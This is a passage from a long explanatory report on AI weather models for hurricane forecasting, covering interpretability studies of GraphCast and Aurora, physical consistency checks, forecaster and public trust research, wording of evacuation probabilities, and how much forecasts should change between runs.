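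The strictest test of whether accurate models depend on the right things used a simpler system, a fluid heated from below. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of network on simulations of this fluid. All four forecast the flow well, with average errors below about 12 per cent after 100 steps. The researchers then compared the networks' gradients with those from a matching adjoint, with a similarity score where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation.

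| Network | Accuracy rank | Similarity to the adjoint |
|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 |

The maps were faithful to the networks, because the gradients correctly predicted how each network would respond to a change, but most of the networks did not respond as the fluid would. Aurora also uses a Swin design. It may not have the same fault, because it learned from different data, but its accuracy alone cannot rule the fault out. Higgs and colleagues similarly found that, in their three-variable system, the network's explanations could depart furthest from the physics where its forecasts were best.

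### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability studies a trained network's internal activity to find what the network represents and uses. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) applied it to GraphCast in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*. GraphCast describes the weather around each of 40,962 points on the globe with 512 internal numbers, and a single number usually responds to many unrelated things. The researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the 512 numbers as a combination of at most 32 features chosen from a list of 4,096.

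Some features matched recognizable weather. One was active around tropical cyclones in every major ocean basin. It scored 0.48 as a cyclone detector, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The best single number inside the model scored 0.01. Other features followed GraphCast's grid instead of the weather, which may be a flaw in the model.

MacMillan and Ouellette tested whether GraphCast uses the cyclone feature by changing the feature's strength during forecasts of Hurricane Ida, which hit Louisiana in 2021. Increasing it by 5 or 10 per cent made the forecast storm stronger, and reducing it made the storm weaker. The track stayed roughly the same. With moderate adjustments, wind and pressure changed together as physics requires, but a 50 per cent increase produced a physically impossible runaway storm.

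This is better evidence than a heat map because the researchers changed the feature and saw the effect. They found that GraphCast contains a signal that helps control a storm's strength, but they cannot yet say what activated it for Ida. They also note that later layers of the network may have repaired the altered forecast, in which case its physical consistency would not come from the feature itself.

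Kasteleyn and Lucic used a different method to look for a storm signal in Aurora's internal activity and did not find a clear one. The main pattern followed the seasons, and stormy and calm days overlapped. They had only 17 stormy days, and their method finds the largest patterns, so it could easily have missed a small feature like the one found in GraphCast.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (Tempest, Beylich and Craig, 2026) presents software for finding patterns inside a model that correspond to weather features. In the first examples, patterns inside GraphCast correlated with low-pressure troughs and humid air. To test whether these patterns affect the forecast, the next step would be to change them and see what happens to it.

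In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) examined how a forecast takes shape. GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather each turn the weather into internal numbers, update those numbers in a series of blocks, and decode the result into a weather map. The researchers used a simple learned conversion to put the numbers from after each block into a form the decoder could use, then decoded them to get a series of draft forecasts.

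The three models worked in similar ways despite their different designs. Much of the forecast was already present before the first block. The draft at that stage had a correlation with the final forecast's changes in mid-level pressure patterns of 0.82 in GraphCast and 0.61 in the other two models. Early blocks then made broad corrections, and later blocks added finer detail. The large-scale winds were in balance with the pressure from the start, while smaller features came closer to balance as the forecast developed.

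If hurricanes follow the same pattern, a model would determine the steering current early and the details of the storm later. Beylich and colleagues did not test this. Their results are averages over 48 forecasts from 2020, each a single step of 6 or 24 hours. A three-day GraphCast forecast has 12 steps with 16 blocks in each. The method also doesn't connect the drafts to the trained weights that produced them.

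Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, also found that different AI models represent the atmosphere in similar ways. They suggest that the models may be solving physical equations of their own. If the models do work alike, agreement between several of them is weaker evidence for a forecast than it seems.

### Testing the forecast against physics

An agency does not need to look inside a model to check its output. For a mature hurricane, the most useful check is gradient wind balance:

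$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + fv$$

Here v is the wind speed around the centre, r is the distance from the centre, Z is the height of a pressure surface, g is gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. At 30 degrees north, a wind of 97 knots 50 km from the centre requires the pressure surface to rise by about 5.5 metres per kilometre outwards. If the forecast surface rises by only 4 metres per kilometre, the balanced wind is about 83 knots. A forecast wind of 97 knots is then inconsistent with the forecast pressure, and the forecaster should ask which is wrong.

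Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a study that found this kind of fault in two AI models. Many of the models' storms looked convincing, but their winds departed from the balance, particularly near the centre. The models also tended to make the inner core too large, especially in strong storms, which could distort a storm surge forecast.

That is consistent with the good balance that Beylich and colleagues found, because they tested a simpler balance that applies to large weather systems outside the tropics. A model can get the steering current right and still produce a hurricane whose wind and pressure do not match.

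Other tests look at conservation laws and at links between variables:

- Air must not appear or vanish, and humidity cannot be negative. *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (2025) notes that most AI models for this range have no built-in physical constraints and can produce negative humidity. It proposes corrections.
- If a researcher corrects one variable, the others should improve too. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) describes a test in which four AI models received perfect temperature, wind or pressure data partway through a 60-day forecast. Two of them spread the correction sensibly to other variables, even in the tropics.
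- Errors in linked variables should go together. *Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* found weaker links between such errors in GraphCast and Pangu-Weather than in a physics-based ensemble mean, for storms that hit the UK in February 2020.

If a forecast fails one of these tests, the forecaster has a specific reason to doubt it. Passing is weaker evidence that the forecast is right, because a forecast can put a perfectly balanced hurricane in the wrong place.

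### Can anyone explain the spread?

An evacuation decision depends on a probability, so an official may need to know why the storm hits the county in 300 of 1,000 ensemble members but not in the rest. Little published work addresses this. The methods above mostly explain one forecast at a time, and a separate heat map for each of the 1,000 members would not explain why they differ.

Some researchers have begun to separate the sources of spread. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) does this with Aardvark Weather, an AI model that works directly from observations. The ensemble has seven groups. Differences between groups represent uncertainty about the observations, and differences within a group represent uncertainty about the model. The total then splits into two parts:

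$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance between group averages} + \text{average variance within groups}$$

Suppose the wind forecasts for a town have a standard deviation of 8 knots between group averages and 6 knots between members within a group. The total variance is 64 + 36 = 100, so 64 per cent of it comes from the observations, and another aircraft flight might narrow the forecast. The flight would help much less if most of the variance came from the model.

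This split shows how large each source is but does not identify the weather pattern responsible. A forecaster could look for the pattern by comparing the ensemble members in which the storm hits the county with those in which it misses. If the high to the east is stronger after 12 hours in the members that miss, the forecaster can say that the risk depends on the high and watch how it develops. This explanation rests on a correlation across members, but officials could use it, and finding it requires no access to the network.

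The spread also depends on choices unrelated to the storm. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) found that the choice of AI model mattered most for accuracy, while the method used to perturb the ensemble had more influence on spread, particularly at short range. Chen and colleagues found that networks with the wrong sensitivities also gave wrong estimates of how uncertainty about the starting state would grow. Explaining the spread therefore doesn't prove that it is right, and *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) treats the relation between AI ensembles and real uncertainty as an open question.

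### The unexplained skill of WeatherNext Cyclones

The developers of WeatherNext Cyclones, the model that forecasters trusted for Isaias, cannot fully explain its success. The model predicts hurricane strength well using a grid of 28-km squares. Strength depends on much smaller processes around the storm's core, so forecasters had long assumed that predicting it well required a far finer grid. A smaller version of the model with 111-km squares also performs well. Google DeepMind says this surprised scientists and calls the reason an open research question.

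Part of the answer may be that the model learned from storm records as well as weather maps. It could have learned which large-scale conditions usually come before strengthening, without representing the core. If so, its forecasts should be least reliable for storms whose cores behave unusually, such as when the eyewall (the ring of strongest winds) collapses and re-forms. Researchers can now test this because Google DeepMind released the code and weights in August 2026. The internal studies described above looked at GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather.

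### Explanation or a verified record?

Some researchers argue that AI models should be judged on more than the accuracy of their forecasts. Bröcker and colleagues want explanation tools to be part of the standard tests, and say that the tests must make sense in meteorological terms if the forecasts are to be accountable. Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the physical realism*, also call for evaluation that goes beyond general scores, especially for high-impact weather. Their case is strongest for models with short track records, and most AI models have records of only a few years. A model that relies on a coincidence in its training data can score well until the coincidence ends.

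The opposing argument is that a long record of checked forecasts matters more than an explanation. Forecasters trusted physics-based models because they had watched them succeed and fail for decades, not because they could follow every calculation. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues say that people generally take some qualities of physics-based forecasts for granted, "perhaps unjustifiably". Asking more of AI models could mean rejecting the better forecast for one that is easier to talk about. The National Hurricane Center favoured DeepMind's track for Isaias because of the model's record that year.

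A model's track record is better evidence than an explanation when deciding whether to believe a 30 per cent chance. A heat map can correctly show which inputs led to a forecast that is wrong, and none of the methods above measures calibration. A physical explanation is still useful for showing the public and, where the law requires it, a court that the forecast made sense.

A model's past record is least useful for a storm unlike any in it. The FourCastNet networks that Sun and colleagues trained without strong hurricanes scored well on ordinary weather, so their record would not have shown that they would underestimate the strength of a Category 5 storm. This is the best argument for explaining forecasts, but it assumes that explanation methods would have found the fault in advance. Researchers could test this by applying the methods to the same networks, using only weak storms, and checking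 whether anything looks wrong.

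## What do forecasters, officials and the public need explained?

Forecasters mostly need to know when a model fails, officials need to know how much to rely on its probability, and residents need to know what could happen to them if they stay. Studies of forecasters suggest that few would consult an explanation of a network's inner workings on the day of a storm.

When an AI model predicts that a hurricane will move towards Destin, a forecaster asks whether the model is right for the right reason, because a model that is right by luck may fail next time. An emergency manager who hears "30 per cent" asks how sure the forecaster is and what to compare that number with. A resident asks why they must leave, and a good answer is about water and roads. A heat map of the starting weather would help neither the manager nor the resident.

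### What forecasters want to know about a new model

Much of the evidence comes from AI2ES, an institute for trustworthy AI in weather forecasting funded by the US National Science Foundation. In *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters for about 90 minutes each. Each forecaster looked at one of two experimental AI tools, one that predicted large hail and one that predicted thunderstorm type. The forecasters rated the tool's trustworthiness from 0 to 10 after a short introduction, then again after reading descriptions of six of its features.

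Three of the 16 forecasters declined to give a first trust rating because they knew too little. The other first ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and the final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, most of them at least 7. Information about how well past forecasts had matched the weather raised trust for 14 forecasters, details of the AI technique for 13, and information about the developers for 11. One forecaster's rating rose from 2 to 8, but that forecaster still wanted personal experience with the tool before trusting it further.

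In a questionnaire before the interviews, the forecasters sorted 20 kinds of information into essential, useful and unnecessary. At least half called it essential to know a tool's failure modes, how well it has performed, and how its performance compares with that of other guidance. The questionnaire also included heat maps and rankings of the most important inputs, but Cains and colleagues don't list these among the items that at least half considered essential. Forecasters did want to know why a tool works or fails, mainly while learning to use it. One asked for that explanation in training before the storm season, not on the day of a severe storm.

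These are the stated opinions of 16 people, and the interviews ended in May 2022, before forecasters used AI weather models daily. The researchers also didn't include a deliberately poor tool, so we can't tell whether reading about a bad model would have raised trust just as much.

The word "AI" made little difference to forecasters. *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) combined these interviews with 13 about coastal fog. The researchers told 17 forecasters that the tool was AI and described it to the other 12 only as "new guidance". The AI label did not hurt forecasters' opinions of the tool, and it made some more enthusiastic. *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* (Harrison, McGovern and colleagues) surveyed participants at a federal test site in 2021 and found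 few differences between how they judged AI tools and other guidance. That counts against the common view that forecasters hesitate over AI because it is opaque.

Practical obstacles may matter more. The Storm Prediction Center, the federal office that forecasts tornadoes and severe thunderstorms, already uses several machine-learning tools. In a talk listed in EGU's *Statistical methods in an era of AI in geosciences* (2026), three of its staff said several problems may have slowed forecasters' adoption of such tools. *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* (McGovern, 2025) summarizes related work by the same staff, which advises developers to sit in on a forecasting shift and find one or two forecasters who will give regular feedback. The advice draws on experience, and nobody has tested it in a controlled trial.

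### Explanations that forecasters would not use

*Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for explaining a neural network that predicts rain up to six hours ahead from radar images. The South Korean researchers designed the system around what forecasters asked for, then had forecasters evaluate it. Forecasters wanted to know how well the network performs in different kinds of rain, why it predicts that a rain cell will grow or fade, and how confident it is in each place.

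The researchers used heat maps to answer the question about reasons. They chose the method that did best in a masking test, so the maps were reasonably faithful to the network. Four forecasters from the Korean weather agency then compared a version that showed only predictions with two versions that added explanations. The forecasters trusted the predictions more with the explanations, but found the heat maps hard to understand. They said they were unlikely to use either the heat maps or the confidence display at work, where they have to decide quickly.

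Four people are too few to be conclusive, but the result is consistent with the American interviews. The heat maps were more useful to the developers. Averaged over 75 cases, they showed that the network draws on radar data from within about 150 km of the forecast location. Rain moving at 60 km an hour crosses that distance in two and a half hours, so Kim and colleagues suspect that the network's predictions from about three hours onward are guesses. A forecaster could use that as a one-line warning without seeing a heat map.

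The confidence display also needed correcting before anyone could rely on it. At six hours, the gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy averaged 32 percentage points, and a statistical correction cut it to less than one point. Without the correction, the display could have misled forecasters even though it was easy to read.

### When trust rises but judgement does not

People's impression of a model can differ from its measured accuracy. McGovern describes a test in spring 2024 in which forecasters and researchers compared week-ahead forecasts from three AI models with those from GFS, the main American physics-based model. They rated GFS best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast best on four. Objective scores favoured GFS less often. The test's organizers suspect that participants liked the more realistic detail in the GFS forecasts.

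A forecaster may have good reason to prefer a forecast that shows a sharp storm in roughly the right place over one of GraphCast's blurred forecasts. But a realistic look can lead people to trust a forecast more than its accuracy justifies, and a convincing explanation can do the same.

To detect this, a researcher has to record decisions as well as opinions. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice in 100 cases and is right in 80. People either follow the advice or choose the opposite.

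| | Correct advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Explanation A | 70 | 20 | 90 | 70 |
| Explanation B | 70 | 5 | 75 | 85 |

Explanation A makes people follow the AI far more often but doesn't increase the number of correct decisions they make. Explanation B raises trust only slightly and helps people notice when the AI is wrong. Anyone who always followed the AI would be right 80 times, so a study should also check whether people with an explanation can do better than that.

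*Beyond Predictions* (2025) has a suitable design, though its task is not weather forecasting. Participants made 40 decisions with advice from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time, and earned a bonus based on the results. They also reported how much they had relied on the advice and what share of the bonus they would pay to get the advice again, so a researcher can compare those answers with the scores.

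Researchers could give forecasters past hurricane cases with the names and dates removed, and ask for a probability before and after they see an explanation. Comparing the Brier scores before and after would show whether the explanation improved their forecasts. Another group could see a heat map from a different storm instead of the correct one. If the wrong map raised trust as much as the right one, forecasters would be responding to how the map looks. Cains et al. and Kim et al. measured trust, but not whether it led to better forecasts.

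### How sure, and compared with what?

Researchers have published very little on how emergency managers use AI weather forecasts. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a case study from Virginia Tech, draws on workshops with American managers. Most were cautious about AI in general and mentioned bias, a lack of transparency and the "black box". RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (2026) reports that managers are choosing AI products with little time, technical capacity or standardized information about how well the products perform. Neither publication tested whether an explanation changes a manager's decision.

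Monique Kuglitsch and colleagues argue in Eos (2025), the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, that developers should tell disaster agencies what data an AI tool was trained on, where it fails and how uncertain its output is. They also call for regular independent audits. These recommendations are sensible, but an emergency manager with an hour to decide whether to order an evacuation also needs something to compare the forecast with.

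People can compare a forecast probability with the ordinary risk. Suppose hurricane-force wind reaches a county on average once in 20 years, always during the six-month hurricane season. The chance in a typical five-day period of the season is about 1 in 730, so a forecast of 30 per cent is about 220 times the ordinary risk.

The manager can also compare the 30 per cent with other forecasts. If a physics-based ensemble gives 15 per cent, the manager should ask which of the two has the better record for this kind of event at this range. For WeatherNext Cyclones, a forecaster could answer that its wind probabilities did better in worldwide tests, though nobody can check them for one county. The manager would learn more about how far to trust the 30 per cent from that answer than from a description of the steering winds.

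### Do probabilities help people decide?

Weather agencies have often left numbers out of public forecasts for fear that people would misunderstand them. The psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested that fear in three experiments published in 2012. Participants played the manager of a road company who had to decide each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 and an icy, unsalted road cost $6,000, so salting saved money on average whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six.

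Participants who saw the chance of freezing trusted the forecast more and made better decisions than those who saw only a forecast temperature. They salted the roads more often when it was needed and less often when it wasn't. When the forecasts became less accurate, participants who saw only temperatures grew reluctant to act, and those who saw probabilities did so less. This matters for evacuation because officials may have to act on a chance well below 50 per cent.

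Joseph Ripberger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2022 review, which they designed to be updated as new studies appear. Most people can use probabilities if forecasters present them carefully. Forecasters should give numbers alongside words such as "likely", because people interpret these words very differently.

The road experiments were very different from a hurricane evacuation. Participants made many decisions, saw the result of each and risked only play money or a small payment. A resident may face one evacuation order in a decade, with children, pets and a job to think about. The experiments show that ordinary people can act sensibly on a low probability, but they don't show how many would leave home at a probability of 30 per cent.

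### False alarms

If officials order evacuations when a calibrated forecast gives a 30 per cent chance of danger, the danger will not arrive about seven times in ten. Many officials worry that people will then ignore the next order.

LeClerc and Joslyn tested this in 2015 with the same road task. Participants received advice on when to salt, and the researchers varied how often it proved unnecessary. Very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast improved decisions and made participants more willing to follow the advice. An agency may therefore gain more from stating the probability than from slightly reducing false alarms.

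Evidence from real hazards on the effect of false alarms is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who surveyed coastal residents after two hurricane threats in 1996, found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated the second time. People get minutes to respond to a tornado warning, but have days to watch a hurricane approach and see why it turned away.

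Some measures of a forecast's economic value now include a penalty for lost trust. Olivetti and colleagues propose one in the EGU programme, but they assume that trust falls after repeated false alarms and don't measure whether it does. An agency using such a measure would need evidence from its own residents to set the penalty.

### Misreading the cone

The best-known picture of hurricane uncertainty is the National Hurricane Center's forecast cone, and people misread it in several ways:

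- **They think places outside the cone are safe.** The storm's centre falls outside the circle for a given hour about one time in three, and surge, rain and wind extend much further.
- **They think the storm is growing.** The cone widens because forecast errors increase with time.
- **They follow the line in the middle.** Kenneth Broad and colleagues described this in a 2007 study of Florida's 2004 hurricane season. Before Hurricane Charley, many people watched the line that led towards Tampa. Charley came ashore further south, well inside the cone.

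The chance of dangerous water in the local evacuation zone is more useful to a resident than a map of the separate tracks from an AI ensemble. In 2017, Lace Padilla, Ian Ruginski and Sarah Creem-Regehr compared maps of separate tracks with maps of a forecast cone. People who saw separate tracks were less likely to think the storm was growing, but they expected more damage at a place if a track crossed it. With 1,000 tracks on the map, almost every house near the coast would have a line through it.

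### Does the public mind that AI made the forecast?

People in Britain say they have less confidence in AI weather forecasts than in physics-based ones. *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* reports a survey of more than 6,000 adults by the Met Office, the national weather service. About 80 per cent said they would be confident making decisions with physics-based forecasts, but only about 40 per cent with AI forecasts. About 78 per cent thought physics-based forecasts were accurate, compared with 45 per cent for AI.

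Part of the gap in confidence between AI and physics-based forecasts reflects a lack of knowledge. The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* reports that about a fifth of people did not know how accurate AI forecasts would be, compared with less than 1 per cent for physics-based ones. Among those with an opinion, roughly 56 per cent expected AI forecasts to be accurate, and the gap narrows from 33 points to about 23. The survey also asked about forecasts that most people had never knowingly used, so we cannot use it to predict how they would respond to a real warning.

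People deciding whether to evacuate respond to more than the forecast. In 2016, Shih-Kai Huang, Michael Lindell and Carla Prater reviewed 49 studies of hurricane evacuation. They found that official warnings, living in a mobile home or a risk area, and expecting serious personal harm consistently made people more likely to leave. An official should therefore lead with the order and the danger, and answer truthfully if someone asks about AI: "Human forecasters issued this forecast. They used AI and physics-based models."

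### A statement an official could make

Suppose it is noon on Thursday, and a set of simulated storms floods homes in zones A and B in 30 per cent of cases. An official could say:

> Everyone in zones A and B must leave now. There is a 3-in-10 chance that seawater more than three feet deep will reach homes here on Friday night, and water that deep can kill. When past forecasts gave that chance, the water came about three times in ten. The storm may miss us. But clearing these zones takes 24 hours, and wind could close the bridges by noon on Friday, so we cannot wait for a more certain forecast. The high school shelter is open.

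| Sentence | What it rests on | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must leave | The official's legal power, and maps of where surge can reach | Read the signed order and compare the zones with the surge maps |
| 3-in-10 chance | The share of simulated storms that put more than three feet of water at homes in the zones | Recount the saved simulations |
| Past forecasts | Calibration for this kind of event | Compare past forecasts of about 30 per cent with measured water levels, counting each storm once |
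| The storm may miss us | The other 70 per cent of simulated storms | Use the same recount |
| 24 hours, and noon on Friday | The county's clearance-time study and the forecast arrival of tropical-storm-force wind | Compare both with traffic counts and wind measurements afterwards |
| The shelter is open | A report from the shelter's manager | Call the shelter |

The second sentence is the easiest to get wrong. Deep water is more likely to reach at least one home in the zones than to reach any particular home. If the forecaster's 30 per cent applies to one street on the seafront, the official should name that street.

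The sentence about past forecasts is the hardest to support, because there may not be the 80 or so independent surge cases needed for a useful check. If nobody has done that check, the official should leave the sentence out.

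## How much should a forecast change from one run to the next?

Hurricane Lowell passed just west of Hawaii on 8 September 2026. Over the last three days of its approach, the expected track shifted well to the east, putting Kauai and Niihau at risk of a direct hit. According to Local 10, DeepMind's model had the smallest track error for the storm, but its forecasts jumped back and forth before settling on the eastward shift. The official forecast had larger errors but moved east in small steps.

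Hawaii had declared a state of emergency by 6 September, Gilbert (2026) reported in *Hurricane Lowell remains powerful Category 4 as Hawaii braces for possible impacts*. Lowell left tens of thousands of homes and businesses without power, according to CBS News' *Hurricane Lowell passing just west of Hawaii* (2026).

James Franklin, who compiled the comparison, thought the official forecast had the right track sooner than DeepMind's did. His view and the average error result can both be true, because the average covers all the forecasts for the storm, while Franklin was looking at how successive forecasts of the closest approach moved.

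### Why forecasters hold back

When a model's track shifts, forecasters often move the official track only part of the way, then wait for the next run to see whether the shift was real. They call this gradual adjustment "continuity," and the National Hurricane Center accepts some loss of accuracy to maintain it.

Limiting how much the forecast changes between runs helps planners because an evacuation is expensive to reverse. If the forecast landfall moves to the next county and back within 12 hours, a county that follows every run will call out its buses, send them home and call them out again. If the shift was only noise, limiting the change also makes the forecast more accurate.

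Smoothing a forecast delays its response to new evidence. Suppose new measurements at noon raise the chance of dangerous surge from 20 to 60 per cent, and the forecaster closes half the remaining gap between the published figure and the new estimate at noon and every six hours after that. The published figures are 40 per cent at noon, 50 at 6 p.m. and 55 at midnight. A county that orders an evacuation at 50 per cent would do so six hours later than it would have without smoothing.

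Holding back a forecast change can also prolong a false alarm. In October 2016, forecasters warned western Washington State of historic winds on Saturday. By late Friday the chance of an extreme storm was falling, but they did not immediately downgrade the forecast. The extreme winds never came, and critics called the forecast a gross exaggeration. *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) argues that forecasters who try to protect trust this way may damage it.

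### The Bayesian standard

In Bayesian statistics, a forecaster starts with a probability and revises it as evidence arrives. Successive probabilities of the same event are coherent if nobody can predict the direction of the next change.

Suppose the chance of surge is 30 per cent today, and tomorrow's aircraft data will move it to either 60 or 10 per cent. The chance of it moving to 60 must be 40 per cent, because 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30. If the forecaster thinks a rise is more likely than that, today's figure should already be above 30.

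*Efficient probability sequences* (Regnier, 2014) shows that the latest probability therefore contains everything useful in the earlier ones. A 40 per cent chance means the same whether yesterday's figure was 20 or 60. An official who expects a further rise because the chance has risen from 20 to 40 per cent is counting the same evidence twice.

Coherence also determines how much the probabilities should move in total. Let p be the first probability and d₁ to dₙ the changes that follow. The last change takes the probability to the outcome Y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The changes add up to Y − p, so squaring gives

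$$(Y-p)^2=\sum_i d_i^2+2\sum_{i<j}d_i d_j$$

The left side equals (1 − p)² with probability p, and p² with probability 1 − p, so its average is p(1 − p). The products on the right average zero, because whatever the earlier change was, the expected later change is zero. This leaves

$$E\left[\sum_i d_i^2\right]=p(1-p)$$

The rule holds no matter how often the forecaster updates or what the evidence is. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses it to test whether people and algorithms revise their probabilities sensibly.

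From a first probability of 30 per cent, the expected total is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Here is a much jumpier path, for a storm that misses:

| Update | Change | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 60% | +0.30 | 0.09 |
| 60% to 20% | −0.40 | 0.16 |
| 20% to 50% | +0.30 | 0.09 |
| 50% to 10% | −0.40 | 0.16 |
| 10% to 0% (outcome) | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Total | | 0.51 |

### One storm and many storms

A total of 0.51 is more than twice the expected figure, but it doesn't show that the forecaster did anything wrong. The expected figure is an average, and the evidence for one storm may have pointed one way and then the other. Because the total can't be negative and averages 0.21 for a coherent forecaster, it could exceed 0.51 in as many as 41 per cent of such cases (0.21 / 0.51). By the same reasoning, an auditor could reject coherence at the usual 5 per cent level only if a single path totalled more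 than 4.2 (0.21 / 0.05). Augenblick and Rabin tighten this kind of limit, but it remains far above 0.51.

A steady climb proves just as little. Regnier gives the National Hurricane Center's daily probabilities of tropical-storm-force wind in New York City on 29 October 2012, as Hurricane Sandy approached: 14, 31, 42, 80 and 92 per cent. The wind came, and the squared changes total 0.21, compared with an expected 0.12. Coherent probabilities also tend to rise before an event that happens, so the climb doesn't show that the forecasters were slow to react.

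The average total becomes informative over many storms. Suppose the totals for storms that start at 30 per cent have a standard deviation of 0.2. If 20 independent storms average 0.51, that is nearly seven standard errors above the expected 0.21, and the probabilities clearly move too much. Detecting an excess of only 20 per cent would take about 180 storms. The auditor can include storms with other starting probabilities by comparing each storm's total with p(1 − p), where p is that storm's starting probability.

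If the total is too high, changes tend to reverse, which suggests noise or overreaction. If it is too low, changes tend to continue, which suggests the forecaster reacts too slowly. Augenblick and Rabin found 20 per cent too much movement among more than 3,000 people forecasting world events, and slightly too little in an algorithm that predicts baseball results.

Regnier later applied related tests to the Center's wind probabilities. *Probability Forecasts Made at Multiple Lead Times* reports evidence that forecasters could have improved the probabilities using information they already had. The probabilities predate the Center's use of AI models.

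### Why a smoothed forecast is incoherent

Smoothing makes the next change predictable. If a forecaster moves the published probability a fraction a of the way towards the current evidence each time, then

$$\text{expected next change}=(1-a)\times\text{last change}$$

In the earlier surge example, a is one half. A reader who knows the forecaster's habit and sees the published figure rise from 20 to 40 per cent can expect it to rise another 10 points at the next run. That reader should already use 60 per cent, because the published 40 is too low. Averaged over many storms, the squared changes would add up to less than p(1 − p).

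The economist William Nordhaus made the same point about economic forecasts in 1987, in a passage Regnier quotes: "efficient forecasts appear jagged because they incorporate all news quickly."

Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, instead propose a score that rewards accuracy but penalizes revisions. When they used it to train a simple statistical model on a standard set of hourly data, successive forecasts of the same hour varied 15.8 per cent less than with ordinary training. Squared errors rose 3.9 per cent for forecasts one step ahead, but fell from the third step onward, by up to about 6 per cent.

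This is consistent with the Bayesian standard. The ordinary model was probably reacting too strongly to its latest data, so damping its revisions removed noise. The same penalty would worsen a forecast that already reacted by the right amount.

### How far should a hurricane track move?

The p(1 − p) rule applies to probabilities, but Lowell's jumps were measured in miles. Augenblick and Rabin show that the expected squared movement of an average position equals the expected fall in variance. Suppose the uncertainty in a storm's position, measured along one line, has a standard deviation of 100 miles three days ahead and 60 miles two days ahead. The typical shift between the two forecasts should be √(100² − 60²), or 80 miles. Without knowing how uncertain DeepMind's model was at each stage, nobody can say whether its track for Lowell moved too much.

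In *Jumpiness in Ensemble Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Tracks*, Richardson, Cloke and colleagues (2024) measured these shifts for storms from 2019 to 2021 in three physics-based ensembles, from ECMWF, the Met Office and the US weather service. Between a five-day forecast and one made 12 hours later for the same moment, the storm's average forecast position typically moves 80 to 90 km sideways. An official who knows this figure can recognize a shift of that size as ordinary.

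They also compared whole ensembles, using a measure of distance related to CRPS. The average distance between successive ensembles was about equal to the average improvement in CRPS from one to the next, so on average these ensembles moved about as much as they should. If forecasts are coherent, the two should be equal, because the rule on squared changes then holds for every possible position at once. The same check on WeatherNext Cyclones would be more informative than the squiggles in one storm's track.

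A forecast that changes little from run to run can still be wrong. For ECMWF's ensemble three to four and a half days ahead, the forecast's error had a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.29 with the size of the latest jump between runs, compared with 0.45 to 0.67 with the spread among ensemble members. An official deciding how far to trust a track should therefore look at how much the members differ, not at whether the last few runs were similar.

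Jumps between forecasts often come from the model rather than the weather. Before Hurricane Laura struck Louisiana in August 2020, ECMWF's ensemble alternated for two days between the western and central Gulf coast. The other two ensembles did not, and across the three seasons, each centre's jumpiest cases were mostly different. Richardson and colleagues suspect that the individual models have faults or that the ensembles have too few members.

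AI models can be steadier than physics-based ones. *AICON* (2026) describes the German weather service's AI model. In April 2026, its forecasts of wind, humidity, pressure and rain changed less erratically from run to run than those of the service's physics-based model. But the developers trained AICON to minimize squared error, and models trained this way forecast an average of possible outcomes, which shifts less than any single outcome. AICON also greatly underestimated the strength of Typhoon Sinlaku, a Category 5 storm that month.

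### Reducing the jumps without hiding the news

One remedy is to use the whole ensemble instead of its mean. Suppose the mean track passes 30 miles west of a town in one run and 30 miles east of it in the next, and the members' positions have a standard deviation of 120 miles both times. The mean track has moved 60 miles, but the chance that the storm's centre passes within 50 miles of the town is 31 per cent in both runs.

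The ensemble mean can also hide a threat that appears in only some members. Quarnstrom (2026) reported in *Lowell Is Expected to Barrel Toward the Hawaiian Islands* that, five days before Lowell's closest approach, models generally predicted it would pass just west of Kauai, but some members of DeepMind's ensemble predicted landfall on the island as a Category 2 hurricane.

Larger ensembles jump less too, because their probabilities contain less sampling error.

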